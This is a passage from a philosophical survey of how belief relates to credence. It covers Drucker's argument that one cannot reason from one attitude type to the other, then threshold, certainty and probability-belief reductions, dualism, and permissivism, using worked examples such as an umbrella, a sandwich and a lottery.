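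Drucker accepts that people can reason to credences. In his example, someone thinks that a friend is equally likely to get a corgi or a cat, and concludes that there is an even chance of the friend getting a dog. But this person starts with a credence about the corgi, so the example doesn't refute the second step of the argument. That step is false only if someone can reason well to an attitude without already having one of the same type.

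### Testing the second step

Every acceptance rule describes a move from credence to belief. Drucker's test case is "It's 95% likely that she'll get a corgi. So she'll get a corgi", which sounds like bad reasoning. It sounds better if the premise is "It's absolutely certain that she'll get a corgi". But someone who is certain of this already believes it, so the reasoning hasn't produced a new belief. Drucker suspects that every case has one of these two defects, because the reasoning gets worse as the credence falls, and the belief is more likely to be there already as the credence rises.

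The first example is weaker evidence than it looks. Its conclusion is a flat statement, which suggests the speaker knows the outcome, as "Your ticket will lose" does. "It's 95 per cent likely, so I think she'll get a corgi" sounds much better. Drucker could reply that "I think" only introduces a guess here, and Nagel's evidence that the phrase often softens a statement somewhat supports this reply.

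Some cases may also avoid both defects. A person can be 97 per cent confident that her umbrella is at the café while still considering the question, and then say, "That's good enough for me. It's at the café." This seems an ordinary way to settle a question. But she is also relying on "good enough for me", which expresses a view about how much the risk of error matters. If she needs that premise, she didn't reach the belief from her credence alone.

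In the other direction, Drucker thinks the best case against his view is an inference from chance to credence. Someone who believes that an atom has an objective chance of 0.2 of decaying within five minutes concludes that it is 0.2 likely to decay in that time. The inference sounds good, and David Lewis's Principal Principle seems to support it. The principle says that if you have no special information about an outcome, your credence in it, given that its objective chance is x, should be x.

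Drucker replies that the principle supports the inference only for someone who is certain of the chance. Suppose a physicist believes that the chance is 0.2, with a credence of 0.9, and gives the other 0.1 to its being 0.7. Her credence that the atom will decay should then be

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25.

If she reasons from her belief alone, she gets 0.2, which is wrong. She would get the right answer if her doubts balanced out, for example if she gave a credence of 0.05 each to chances of 0.1 and 0.3. But she can't tell whether they balance out without consulting her credences about the chance, and then she is reasoning from credences.

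This argument sets a very high standard for reasoning from belief. If beliefs simplify reasoning, we should expect slightly wrong answers, and few people would call it bad reasoning to leave out Los Angeles and put the chance of rain at the tennis at 0.8 instead of 0.772. If the physicist's credence in her belief about the chance were 0.98, her answer could be wrong by at most 0.016. Dogramaci sets such inferences aside when he looks for infallible rules, but he still counts fallible inferences as reasoning. By that more relaxed standard, the second step of Drucker's argument looks false.

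People often reason from belief to credence. Someone who believes that a lottery is fair and has a hundred tickets concludes that ticket 1 is 99 per cent likely to lose, without first asking how confident she is that the lottery is fair. She can reach that number because her belief is about chances. She couldn't get a number from the belief that ticket 1 will lose, just as Sarah can't get one from her belief that the sandwich is almond butter.

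### Would a range do better?

A belief might seem to fit a range of credences better than a single one. Some philosophers think people can have imprecise credences, which cover an interval, and that poor evidence sometimes requires them. In a case from Adam Elga, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste would seem to go beyond the evidence.

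Drucker doubts that anyone can reason to an imprecise credence from a different type of attitude. Suppose someone is certain that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. It doesn't follow that her credence should cover that whole interval, since she may also know that the chance is exactly 0.5. She needs a reason to treat every value in the interval alike, and her premise doesn't supply one. Likewise, Sarah's belief is compatible with every credence from 0.8 to 1, but that gives her no reason to treat 0.8 and 0.995 as equally good answers.

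### Arguments that one can reason with

Philosophers often argue that people ought to have credences. Drucker's example is the preface paradox, where he reads Christensen as saying that a book's author should stop simply believing her claims and have high credences in them instead. If this argument convinces her, she believes that she ought to have a credence of 0.98 in claim 38, but that belief doesn't give her the credence. She can't get it by reasoning "I ought to have a credence of 0.98 in claim 38, so it's 98 per cent likely", because what she ought to think about the claim is no evidence that it's 98 per cent likely. She could add the premise that if she ought to have that credence, the claim is 98 per cent likely. But accepting this premise probably amounts to having a conditional credence, so she would already be starting from a credence.

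Drucker calls an argument *facilitating* if a person can use it in the reasoning by which she meets the requirement, and *non-facilitating* if she can't. He considers the Dutch book and accuracy arguments non-facilitating. When Maya's credences are 0.75 that her umbrella is at the café and 0.30 that it isn't, the Dutch book argument shows that she can be made to take a certain loss of $5, but this is no evidence about where the umbrella is. Similarly, when her credence that it is at the café is 0.90, believing that it is there has an expected score of 0.5, but it would be strange for her to conclude from this good expected score that the umbrella is there.

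A non-facilitating argument can still establish a real requirement if people have some other way to meet it. Maya can correct her credences without thinking about bets. Dogramaci proposes a rule that if you know two things can't both be true, you may add your credences in them to get your credence that one or the other is. In his example, someone thinks Smith and Jones each have a 1/3 chance of getting a job that only one person can get, and concludes that there is a 2/3 chance one of them will get it. By a related rule, Maya could keep her credence of 0.75 for the café and work out that her credence for elsewhere should be 0.25.

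Drucker's view is more of a problem for the accuracy argument for the Lockean thesis. The argument identifies which beliefs have the best expected accuracy score given a person's credences. But to follow the thesis she has to form those beliefs, and if Drucker is right, she can't reach them from her credences by good reasoning. The theorem would still hold, but a defender of the thesis would have to explain how people are supposed to follow it.

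### Picking a number

Perhaps Sarah can simply pick a credence. In the puzzle of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey has no reason to prefer either of two bales of hay. People solve such problems easily, as when they take one of two identical boxes of cereal from a shelf. Drucker considers whether someone who believes that her friend will get a corgi could pick a credence of 0.9 in the same way. When people say how likely a candidate is to win an election, several numbers often seem about right, and they say "0.6" without any reason to prefer it to 0.61.

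This suggestion assumes only that the person can't tell which credence is best, not that the evidence permits more than one. If picking counts as reasoning, the suggestion contradicts the second step of Drucker's argument. If picking doesn't count, the suggestion contradicts the first step, because a person could then meet a requirement rationally without reasoning her way to the new attitude.

Drucker doubts that picking a number can give someone a credence, because a credence involves a commitment to a view of the world that a mere pick lacks. If you pick one of two boxes of cereal but absent-mindedly take the other, you have no reason to put it back. Someone who knows she only picked 0.9 should feel just as free to drop it, so Drucker thinks she has a guess rather than a credence. Holguín would presumably disagree, at least about belief, since he argues that people often literally choose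 what they think.

The cereal example may make picking look more casual than it has to be. Two friends who pick one of two equally good cafés to meet in have a reason to stick to their choice. Likewise, if Sarah picks a credence and builds other estimates on it, she has a reason not to change it halfway through the calculation. But this gives her no evidence that the number is right. If every credence from 0.97 to 0.995 seems equally good to her, picking 0.995 could lead her to serve Algernon the sandwich, while picking 0.97 could lead her to keep it from him. Picking is reckless when different numbers in the range would lead to different decisions, and harmless otherwise. It seems fine for her to use a picked number provisionally while she thinks further.

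### What survives if Drucker is right

Drucker says explicitly that Conservation of Attitudes leaves wide-scope norms open. It could still be irrational for Maya to have a credence of 0.97 and lack the belief, as long as rationality didn't require her to form the belief *because* she has the credence.

The word "merely" also allows for the evidence to support both attitudes. Maya's memory of the chair, for example, may support both a credence of 0.90 that the umbrella is at the café and a belief that it is there. The Lockean thesis could then correctly describe which beliefs and credences go together, with neither attitude explaining why she should have the other. But there would be no narrow-scope norm for moving from one to the other, and anyone who wants people to derive their beliefs from their credences needs something close to such a norm.

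Drucker ends by sketching a second argument for his principle. Believing that a friend will get a corgi answers the question of what kind of dog she will get, while having a credence answers the different question of how likely she is to get a corgi. If epistemology doesn't govern which questions people ask, it can't require them to have beliefs or credences in the first place. This seems to fit Sarah's case well. Her need to ask how likely it is that the sandwich is almond butter is practical, because peanuts would kill her nephew. Once she asks, her answer should fit her evidence, whatever she believed before.

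### Rational changes that may not be reasoning

The first step of the argument assumes that reasoning is the only way to form a new attitude rationally. Drucker says he can't think of another, but perception seems to be one. When Maya sees her umbrella on the chair, she rationally comes to believe it is there without inferring it from anything.

An automatic change of credence might be rational in the same way. *Reasoning Beyond Belief (Acquisition)* discusses John Broome's similar suggestion that people can't directly reason their way out of a belief, but that automatic processes can remove one of two contradictory beliefs. The paper objects that nobody can have a duty to undergo an automatic process, any more than a duty to digest in a certain way. That objection seems hasty for processes that people can influence, as Maya does when she goes to the café to look, even though she can't decide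 what she will see.

The same paper argues that people can reason to many attitudes besides belief. For example, someone who learns that a huge bear broke into an empty shop can reason that people might have been hurt, and so come to feel relief. This doesn't contradict Conservation of Attitudes, because relief is neither accurate nor inaccurate. But if people can reason from beliefs to relief, no general rule confines reasoning to one type of attitude, so Drucker has to rely on what is special about belief and credence.

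People also use objects to update their opinions. Munroe's *What's So Special About Reasoning?* gives the examples of writing premises on a whiteboard and moving the beads of an abacus. Someone who enters the facts about a lottery into a calculator and adopts the credence it displays has changed her mind in a controlled and sensible way, even if we don't call the whole process reasoning.

### If there is nothing to cross

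All of this assumes that belief and credence are different types of attitude. If belief is just a credence above a threshold, someone whose credence is above that threshold already has the belief and doesn't need to reason their way to it. If credences are beliefs about probability, as Buchanan and Dogramaci think, then reasoning between the two is reasoning from one belief to another. They add that, on this view, conditionalization is an ordinary inference. For example, Maya believes that if the umbrella isn't at the café, the probability that it is on the bus is 0.6. When she learns that it isn't at the café, she concludes that the probability that it is on the bus is 0.6.

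Either view would remove Drucker's barrier, but Sarah still couldn't infer an exact credence from her belief. On the threshold view, she can infer only that her credence is at least 0.8. On Buchanan and Dogramaci's view, the belief that it is 98 per cent likely to be almond butter is separate from the belief that it is almond butter, and doesn't follow from it.

Her credence has to come from her evidence. Often she can recall what Hannah said and how reliable Hannah is. But Dogramaci notes that rational people often remember a conclusion and forget the premises. They can still ask how often beliefs of that kind turn out to be true.

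Claire can do this after she and Mallory get different answers for the lunch bill. Suppose each of them independently gets such sums right 95 per cent of the time, and that they never make the same mistake. The probability that Claire is right and Mallory wrong is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the reverse is equally probable. The probability that both are wrong is 0.0025. Given that they disagree, Claire's credence in her own answer should be 0.0475/0.0975, or about 0.49, although a minute earlier she simply believed it.

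Sarah may have forgotten why she believes the right-hand sandwich is almond butter. If about 97% of her beliefs about the contents of her fridge are true, and she has nothing else to go on, then 0.97 is a sensible credence for this one, and Algernon should have the tuna.

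## Whether belief is anything beyond credence

Norms for moving between belief and credence apply only if the two are distinct, and philosophers disagree about whether they are. If Sarah's belief that the right-hand sandwich is almond butter were simply a high credence, she would have nothing to convert when Algernon came into the kitchen.

### Three kinds of reduction

Someone who says that belief reduces to credence may mean any of three things:

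- Identity: believing something is the same thing as having a certain sort of credence in it.
- Supervenience: two people cannot differ in their beliefs without also differing in their credences.
- Grounding: people have the beliefs they do because of their credences.

The threshold view makes the identity claim that belief is just high enough credence. Moon and Jackson (2020), in *Credence*, borrow Mark Kaplan's comparison with being a millionaire, which is just having enough money. Identity implies supervenience, because if two people have the same wealth, either both are millionaires or neither is. But supervenience doesn't imply identity. Jackson, in *On the Independence of Belief and Credence*, points out that belief and credence could be separate states that always go together. If they had to go together, belief would supervene on credence without being a kind of credence. Supervenience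 also leaves open which explains the other. For example, Maya's height in centimetres fixes her height in inches, and vice versa. A grounding claim adds that credences explain beliefs.

If a person's beliefs supervene on her credences, we can work out what she believes from her credences, though we may need all of them and not just one. But supervenience would also make norms for moving from credence to belief pointless, since if nobody could have Maya's credences without her beliefs, there would be no point in telling her to form those beliefs.

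### Belief as enough confidence

Foley held that belief is confidence above a threshold. Dorst's accuracy argument suits this view because it explains where the threshold might come from, although a dualist can accept the argument too. The view's main attraction is that it is economical, since credences and preferences already seem to explain what people do and a second attitude seems unnecessary. The view also explains how beliefs vary in strength. If someone already believes that her train is at nine and the timetable confirms it, her belief becomes stronger because her confidence rises.

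People's beliefs and credences don't always match as the threshold view says they must. In one of Jackson's cases, a jealous man, Jim, can't shake the belief that his partner is cheating on him, though he has almost no evidence and admits that it is improbable. A philosopher who has read Nelkin might suspend judgement about whether her lottery ticket will lose, even though her credence that it will is 0.99. Jim is irrational and the philosopher may be too, but that doesn't help the threshold view, because it implies that such people can't exist.

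Letting the threshold move with the stakes makes Jim's case harder to explain. Whether his partner is faithful matters a great deal to him, so his threshold for believing it should be high, yet he believes it at a low credence. A defender could say instead that Jim's mind is divided, with a high credence in one part and a low one in another. Jackson replies that this doesn't apply to people like the philosopher, who has thought the matter through and whose mind isn't divided.

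A better reply is that the philosopher does believe her ticket will lose. She makes no plans for the money and would be astonished to win, and her theory explains why she won't call this belief. Jackson herself asks what distinguishes someone who believes a proposition at a credence of 0.7 from someone who suspends judgement at 0.7, and offers only preliminary answers. The stolen phone case suggests one. Two people could both be 0.91 confident that Jake took the phone, while one accuses him and the other keeps looking for the culprit. That looks like a difference in belief, and a defender of the threshold view has to explain it by some other difference, such as how much each minds making a false accusation.

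On the threshold view, believing something is just having a high enough credence in it, so there is no further step from credence to belief for a norm to regulate. The only norms Maya can follow are those for credence. If she follows them in the lottery case, her beliefs won't be closed under deduction, because she will believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will.

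### Belief as certainty

A second group of reductionists set the threshold at 1. On this view, beliefs are closed under conjunction, at least for finite sets, and a believer takes what she believes for granted because she has ruled everything else out.

If the required credence is 1 in every situation, hardly anyone believes anything. Suppose somebody offers Maya a bet that pays $1 if her umbrella is at the café and costs her $1,000,000 if it isn't. If her credence is 1, she should expect to gain $1 and accept. If it is 0.9999, she should expect to lose about $99. Everyone in her position would refuse, and many people would refuse a similar bet on a simple arithmetical truth if the penalty were a lifetime of torture.

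Roger Clarke, Daniel Greco and Dylan Dodd avoid this result by making credence relative to a context. On their view, as Gao explains in *Credal sensitivism*, a context consists of the possibilities that a person is taking seriously, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. While Maya considers only the café, her credence that the umbrella is there is 1. If she starts to take the bus seriously but still ignores the office, her credence falls to 0.90/0.96, or about 0.94, and she no longer believes that the umbrella is at the café. Offering her the bet is likely to make her take the bus seriously, so she can refuse the bet even if she believed a minute earlier that the umbrella was at the café.

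Gao objects that if every belief has a credence of 1, credence can't explain why people hold some beliefs more confidently than others. For example, Gao believes both that one plus one is two and that Gao's partner was a good footballer before they met, but is surer of the sum. Clarke answers that a person would keep the firmer belief in more contexts, including ones where they take more possibilities of error seriously. Gao finds this ad hoc because it makes confidence in what we believe different from confidence in what we think merely likely, and the word "confident" doesn't seem to have two meanings.

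Clarke could say that comparing two beliefs creates a new context, in which the person considers ways of being wrong about the football and their credence drops below 1. That would give "confident" a single meaning. But on this account, anyone who made the comparison would stop believing that the partner was a good footballer, and it is natural to say "I believe both, but I'm surer of the sum."

A related problem concerns people who admit that they are fallible. It sounds fine to say that the Roman Empire fell in 476 but that some of the records might be mistaken. On the contextual view, somebody who takes that possibility seriously loses her belief about 476, along with every other belief she takes to rest on such records. Gao adds that people still have beliefs in dreamless sleep, when they aren't taking any possibilities seriously. If a context can contain no possibilities, the sleeper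 believes everything, because every claim is trivially true in all the possibilities when there are none. If a context must contain at least one, she believes nothing. The problem about sleep seems fixable, since the context could consist of the possibilities she would take seriously if she woke up, but the problem about fallibility is harder to fix.

If belief always requires a credence of 1, the only way to acquire a belief is to become certain, and the norms for credence cover that. The contextual view leaves room for a further norm, because Maya comes to believe when she stops treating the bus as a serious possibility, and she can do so wisely or rashly. This norm would govern which possibilities she may ignore. It couldn't be a rule about her credences in the context, because by then the ignored possibilities have a credence of 0.

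### Credence as a belief about probability

One can also run the reduction the other way. According to the view that Moon and Jackson set out, having a credence of 0.6 that it will rain just is believing that rain is 0.6 likely. A vaguer confidence is a belief that it will probably rain, and someone who believes only that it might rain has some credence above 0. (Moon holds this view and Jackson doesn't. They wrote the paper together because both thought that other philosophers had dismissed it too quickly.)

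Moon and Jackson take the "likely" in these beliefs to mean probable on the evidence, since it can't refer to the believer's own credences without making the account circular. It can't refer to frequencies either, because, as David Christensen observed, someone can have a credence of 0.4 that Jocko cheated in a test without any view about how often people like Jocko cheat.

One good argument for the view comes from complicated thoughts about likelihood. Amy might think it 50 per cent likely that her package has arrived *if* it is at least twice as likely that the postman is back from holiday as that the post office lost the package. If the likelihood is part of what she believes, she has an ordinary belief with complicated content. But if it is part of her attitude, it is hard to say what that attitude is, and one can always invent harder examples.

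The appeal to evidence makes it hard to explain disagreement. Suppose Maya thinks that rain is 75 per cent likely and her friend thinks it 25 per cent likely. If each has a belief about what their own evidence supports, both beliefs may be true, but they surely disagree. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that such a belief isn't about anybody's evidence in particular, much as a child can believe that it is noon without thinking about time zones. Whoever assesses the belief should use her own present evidence, so Maya should count her friend's belief as false if it doesn't fit her own evidence.

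#### Dogs, bees and sentences that are hard to follow

Keith Frankish objected that children and animals have degrees of confidence but no concept of probability. Moon and Jackson answer that the concepts needed can be very simple. They use Seth Yalcin's example, "Fido thinks I might give him a bone". Hardly anyone would object to this remark, and it can be true even if Fido lacks the concept of evidence. Bees are a harder case. Suppose one spot has nectar nine times out of ten and another five times out of ten, and the bees always try the better one first. Moon and Jackson suggest that mechanisms inside the bee produce this behaviour without the bee being confident of anything, just as a reflex pulls your hand off a hot stove before you know the stove is hot.

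This reply is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test. Moon and Jackson credit an animal with the concept of likelihood if it seems clever enough to have credences, and deny that it has credences if it seems too simple to have the concept. They acknowledge that the details need more research.

Jackson (2021), in *Why Credences Are Not Beliefs*, gives her own argument against the view. Suppose Sally tells her mother about a quarrel between two friends: Billy says Erica said that she knows he thinks she is angry with him. Her mother can only just follow this, and couldn't follow anything more complex.

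1. Sally's mother grasps the claim, so she can be fairly confident that it is true.
2. The claim that it is *probably* true is more complex, so she can't grasp it.
3. Nobody can believe what she can't grasp.
4. So she has a credence without the matching belief about probability.

A critic may doubt that anyone's understanding ever has such a sharp limit, but Jackson replies that a single possible case is enough. The second step is more vulnerable. Most philosophers think that disbelieving a claim is believing its negation, and a negation is also more complex than the original. By the same reasoning, Sally's mother could believe the claim but couldn't disbelieve it. Jackson prefers to answer that disbelief is a separate attitude. She also suggests that "not" may not add the relevant kind of complexity, but then a defender of the belief-first view will say the same about "probably". Jackson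 thinks that an exact modifier such as "it is 0.7 probable that" plainly adds more. Perhaps it does, but people who can barely understand a claim seldom have a credence of exactly 0.7 in it.

#### Evidence that points one way or the other

In a more damaging case, due to Jason Konek, a person knows that her evidence settles a question but can't tell which way. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, fills in the details. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of a certain enormous prime number, 2 to the power of 82,589,933 minus 1, is 1 or 3. She also knows that a prime of this size must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Her evidence entails the answer, but she hasn't done the sum, so her credence is 0.5. She doesn't believe that the evidential probability is 0.5, however, because she knows that it is either 0 or 1. (The package has arrived. The last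 digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, and 82,589,933 is one more than a multiple of 4, so this power ends in 2 and the prime in 1.)

Moon and Jackson reply that Amy's total evidence includes the fact that her other evidence is too complicated for her, and that on this total evidence the probability that the package has arrived is about a half. But if some of her evidence entails that it has arrived, the axioms fix the probability at 1 whatever evidence she adds. Moon and Jackson could appeal to a looser notion of probability, on which it is unlikely that 567 times 123 is 69,741 until one has worked it out. But this notion doesn't obey the axioms, and one attraction of the view was that it seemed to explain why credences should obey them, since a person who broke the axioms would have inconsistent beliefs about probability.

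Lennertz replies instead that Amy doesn't believe that the probability is 50 per cent but *accepts* it for the purpose of deciding what to do, such as whether to ask a neighbour to look on the porch. He compares her to Zelda, who keeps calculating a tip and alternately gets $45 and $55. Her parking meter is running out, so she settles on $50, although she is sure that it's wrong. Lennertz leaves open whether Amy's acceptance counts as a credence. If it does, some credences are acceptances and not beliefs, and if it doesn't, Amy only acts as if she had a credence of 0.5. He leans towards the second option because it is less clear that a person must avoid accepting inconsistent things than that she must avoid believing them.

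Both options have problems. People accept things voluntarily and for a purpose, but Amy would be just as unsure about her package if she had nothing to decide. It also seems wrong to deny that she is 50 per cent confident, since she would describe herself that way. We also need to explain why she accepts 50 per cent and not 10. The obvious explanation is that she is no more confident of 1 or 3 than of 7 or 9, but this confidence is the kind of state that the account was meant to explain.

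#### Translation and reduction

In his 2026 blog post *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, Schwarz argues that even a perfect translation wouldn't be enough. He describes a person who bets on a proposition and calls herself confident of it, but judges that her evidence makes it improbable. She may be irrational, but the description makes sense, so a high credence can't simply be a belief about evidential probability. Schwarz then repairs the proposal by treating "the probability of rain is 0.6" as true or false relative to a probability function, with no mention of evidence. A person believes it exactly when her credence in rain is 0.6.

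Schwarz is willing to grant this equivalence. But an ordinary belief represents the world as being a certain way, and the belief that the probability is 0.6 doesn't. We may be able to understand what that belief is only if we already know what a credence is. In that case, we have translated talk of credence into talk of belief without reducing credence to belief. The objection seems right, and the repair strengthens it against Buchanan and Dogramaci, because evidential probability was the part of their account that we could understand without mentioning anyone's credences.

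Schwarz also complains that if standard decision theory is correct, only beliefs about probability would guide action. Maya would act on her belief that her umbrella is 0.90 likely to be at the café, not on her belief that it is there.

On the belief-first view, moving from credence to belief is a real transition, an inference from one belief to another. A rule such as the Lockean thesis would specify when Maya should go from "it is very probably at the café" to "it is at the café". The lottery and preface paradoxes would arise for that inference just as they do for credences.

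### Two attitudes

Dualists hold that neither attitude reduces to the other. Buchak argues that they respond to different features of the evidence, as in the case of the stolen phone. In *Belief and Credence*, Jackson (2019) argues from what each attitude does. She argues that beliefs, unlike merely high credences, let people take a stand on how things are, underlie praise and blame, and simplify reasoning. Credences explain the behaviour of children and animals, which she thinks beliefs about probability can't do.

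Treating belief and credence as separate states makes the mind more complicated. Jackson argues that this is justified because each state has a clear role, and doubts that the belief-first view is simpler overall. But a difference in roles doesn't prove that there are two states, since one state could have both roles. On Clarke's view, for instance, beliefs simplify reasoning because they are credences from which a person has dropped some possibilities. Buchak's argument is stronger, because if one person can reasonably believe something at a credence of 0.85 and another can reasonably suspend judgement at 0.91, it is hard to see how a single scale of confidence could account for both.

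Schwarz doubts that ungraded belief exists. Nobody asks how our graded desires relate to our ungraded ones, because every desire has some strength. Only the word "desire" is ungraded, and we can ask when it applies. He thinks the same may be true of "belief". A dualist can answer that belief differs from desire because one can close a question by believing an answer to it. But dualists still have to show that people close questions in a way that no pattern of credences captures, and they can't show this just by pointing out that we have the word "belief".

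If dualism is true, norms can govern both the move from credence to belief and the move back, and Drucker's doubts about whether anyone can reason from one attitude to the other become important. A dualist can still hold that a rational person's beliefs follow from her credences by some rule. How plausible this is depends on how far the two attitudes may vary independently.

### How far apart they can come

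Jackson calls this the independence question and divides it in two. One part concerns which combinations of belief and credence are psychologically possible, and the other which of them are rational. Jim's combination is possible but not rational. Her candidates for rational mismatches include these, with the figure for the book taken from the earlier example of a hundred claims:

| Attitude | Credence | Proposition |
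|---|---|---|
| Suspends | 0.83 | This die won't land on six |
| Suspends | 1 | A fair coin tossed for ever won't always land heads |
| Believes | 0.37 | Everything in my book is true |
| Believes | 0.23 | The bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company |

The last case comes from Martin Smith. A witness who is 85 per cent reliable says that a Blue Bus vehicle hit someone, and you then learn that the company ran only 5 per cent of the buses that day. Your credence should fall to

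(0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.23.

Smith thinks you may go on believing the witness, since a mistake would still need explaining.

Many philosophers accept the first kind of mismatch but not the second. Jackson argues that accepting the first makes it hard to reject the second. If Maya may suspend judgement on whether her ticket will lose when her credence that it will lose is 0.99, she may also suspend judgement on whether it will win when her credence that it will win is 0.01. Suspension is then compatible with almost any credence, and it is unclear why belief should be different.

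High credence might be necessary for rational belief without being sufficient, so that a person also needs the right kind of evidence or needs to be considering the right question. The question-relative rule, for example, requires high credence for every belief but still excludes the lottery beliefs. So the first two rows of the table don't imply the last two, which need separate support, such as Smith's theory.

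Jackson, in *How Low Can You Go?*, goes further and recommends such a combination to philosophers. Able people disagree about nearly every philosophical theory, which seems a reason to be less confident of one's own. But if disagreement forced philosophers to give up their beliefs, they could hardly take a stand on anything. Jackson proposes that they lower their credences and keep their beliefs. Suppose someone is a libertarian about free will, so she thinks that people act freely but couldn't if earlier causes determined everything they did. After taking her critics into account, she might have a credence of 0.55 in libertarianism, 0.25 in compatibilism (the view that freedom and determinism can coexist) and 0.20 in hard determinism (the view that determinism is true and nobody is free). Jackson thinks she may believe libertarianism, and could still do so if her credence in it were 0.48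 and her credence in each rival were much lower.

At 0.48, she is more confident that libertarianism is false than true. Jackson replies that inquiry aims to find the true theory and not just to eliminate false ones, so she should compare libertarianism with each of its rivals rather than with its negation. This is a good reason to keep working on the theory but a weaker reason to believe it, because whatever she infers from it will rest on a premise she thinks is probably false. Other philosophers say that she should merely accept or endorse the theory for the purposes of research. Jackson finds this too weak an attitude to account for convictions such as that factory farming is wrong. Yet she also says that someone who believes, with low credence, that eating factory-farmed meat is permissible may have to act on the credence because of the moral risk. If people should set such a belief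 aside whenever much depends on it, it begins to look rather like acceptance.

### One credence, more than one reasonable attitude

Even if belief and credence never diverge this much, a credence may not determine what to believe. Suppose that a body of evidence always permits exactly one credence, and that each credence permits exactly one of belief, disbelief and suspension. Then, as Maya's evidence slowly improves, there must be a point at which suspending judgement is the only rational response, but the slightest further improvement makes it irrational. It is more plausible that over some range, say from 0.8 to 0.9, she could reasonably either believe or suspend judgement. If so, either a body of evidence sometimes permits more than one credence, or a credence sometimes permits more than one of these attitudes, or both.

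James's two aims suggest why. If Maya assigns a value of 1 to a true belief and −4 to a false one, her threshold is 0.8. If her friend minds error more and assigns −9 to a false belief, his threshold is 0.9. When both have a credence of 0.85 that the umbrella is at the café, she does best to believe it and he does best to suspend judgement, and neither has misread the evidence. Jackson argues in *A Defense of Intrapersonal Belief Permissivism* that more than one attitude may be rational even for one person with one body of evidence. One of her arguments appeals to the idea that a thinker can do more than rationality requires. Elsewhere, she suggests that a Lockean could have two thresholds, a lower one at which belief is permissible and a higher one at which it is required.

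This possibility matters for the nature of belief as well as for its norms. If Maya and her friend share every credence but she believes something he doesn't, belief doesn't supervene on credence. A defender of the threshold view can reply that a person's values determine their threshold, so belief supervenes on credences and values together.
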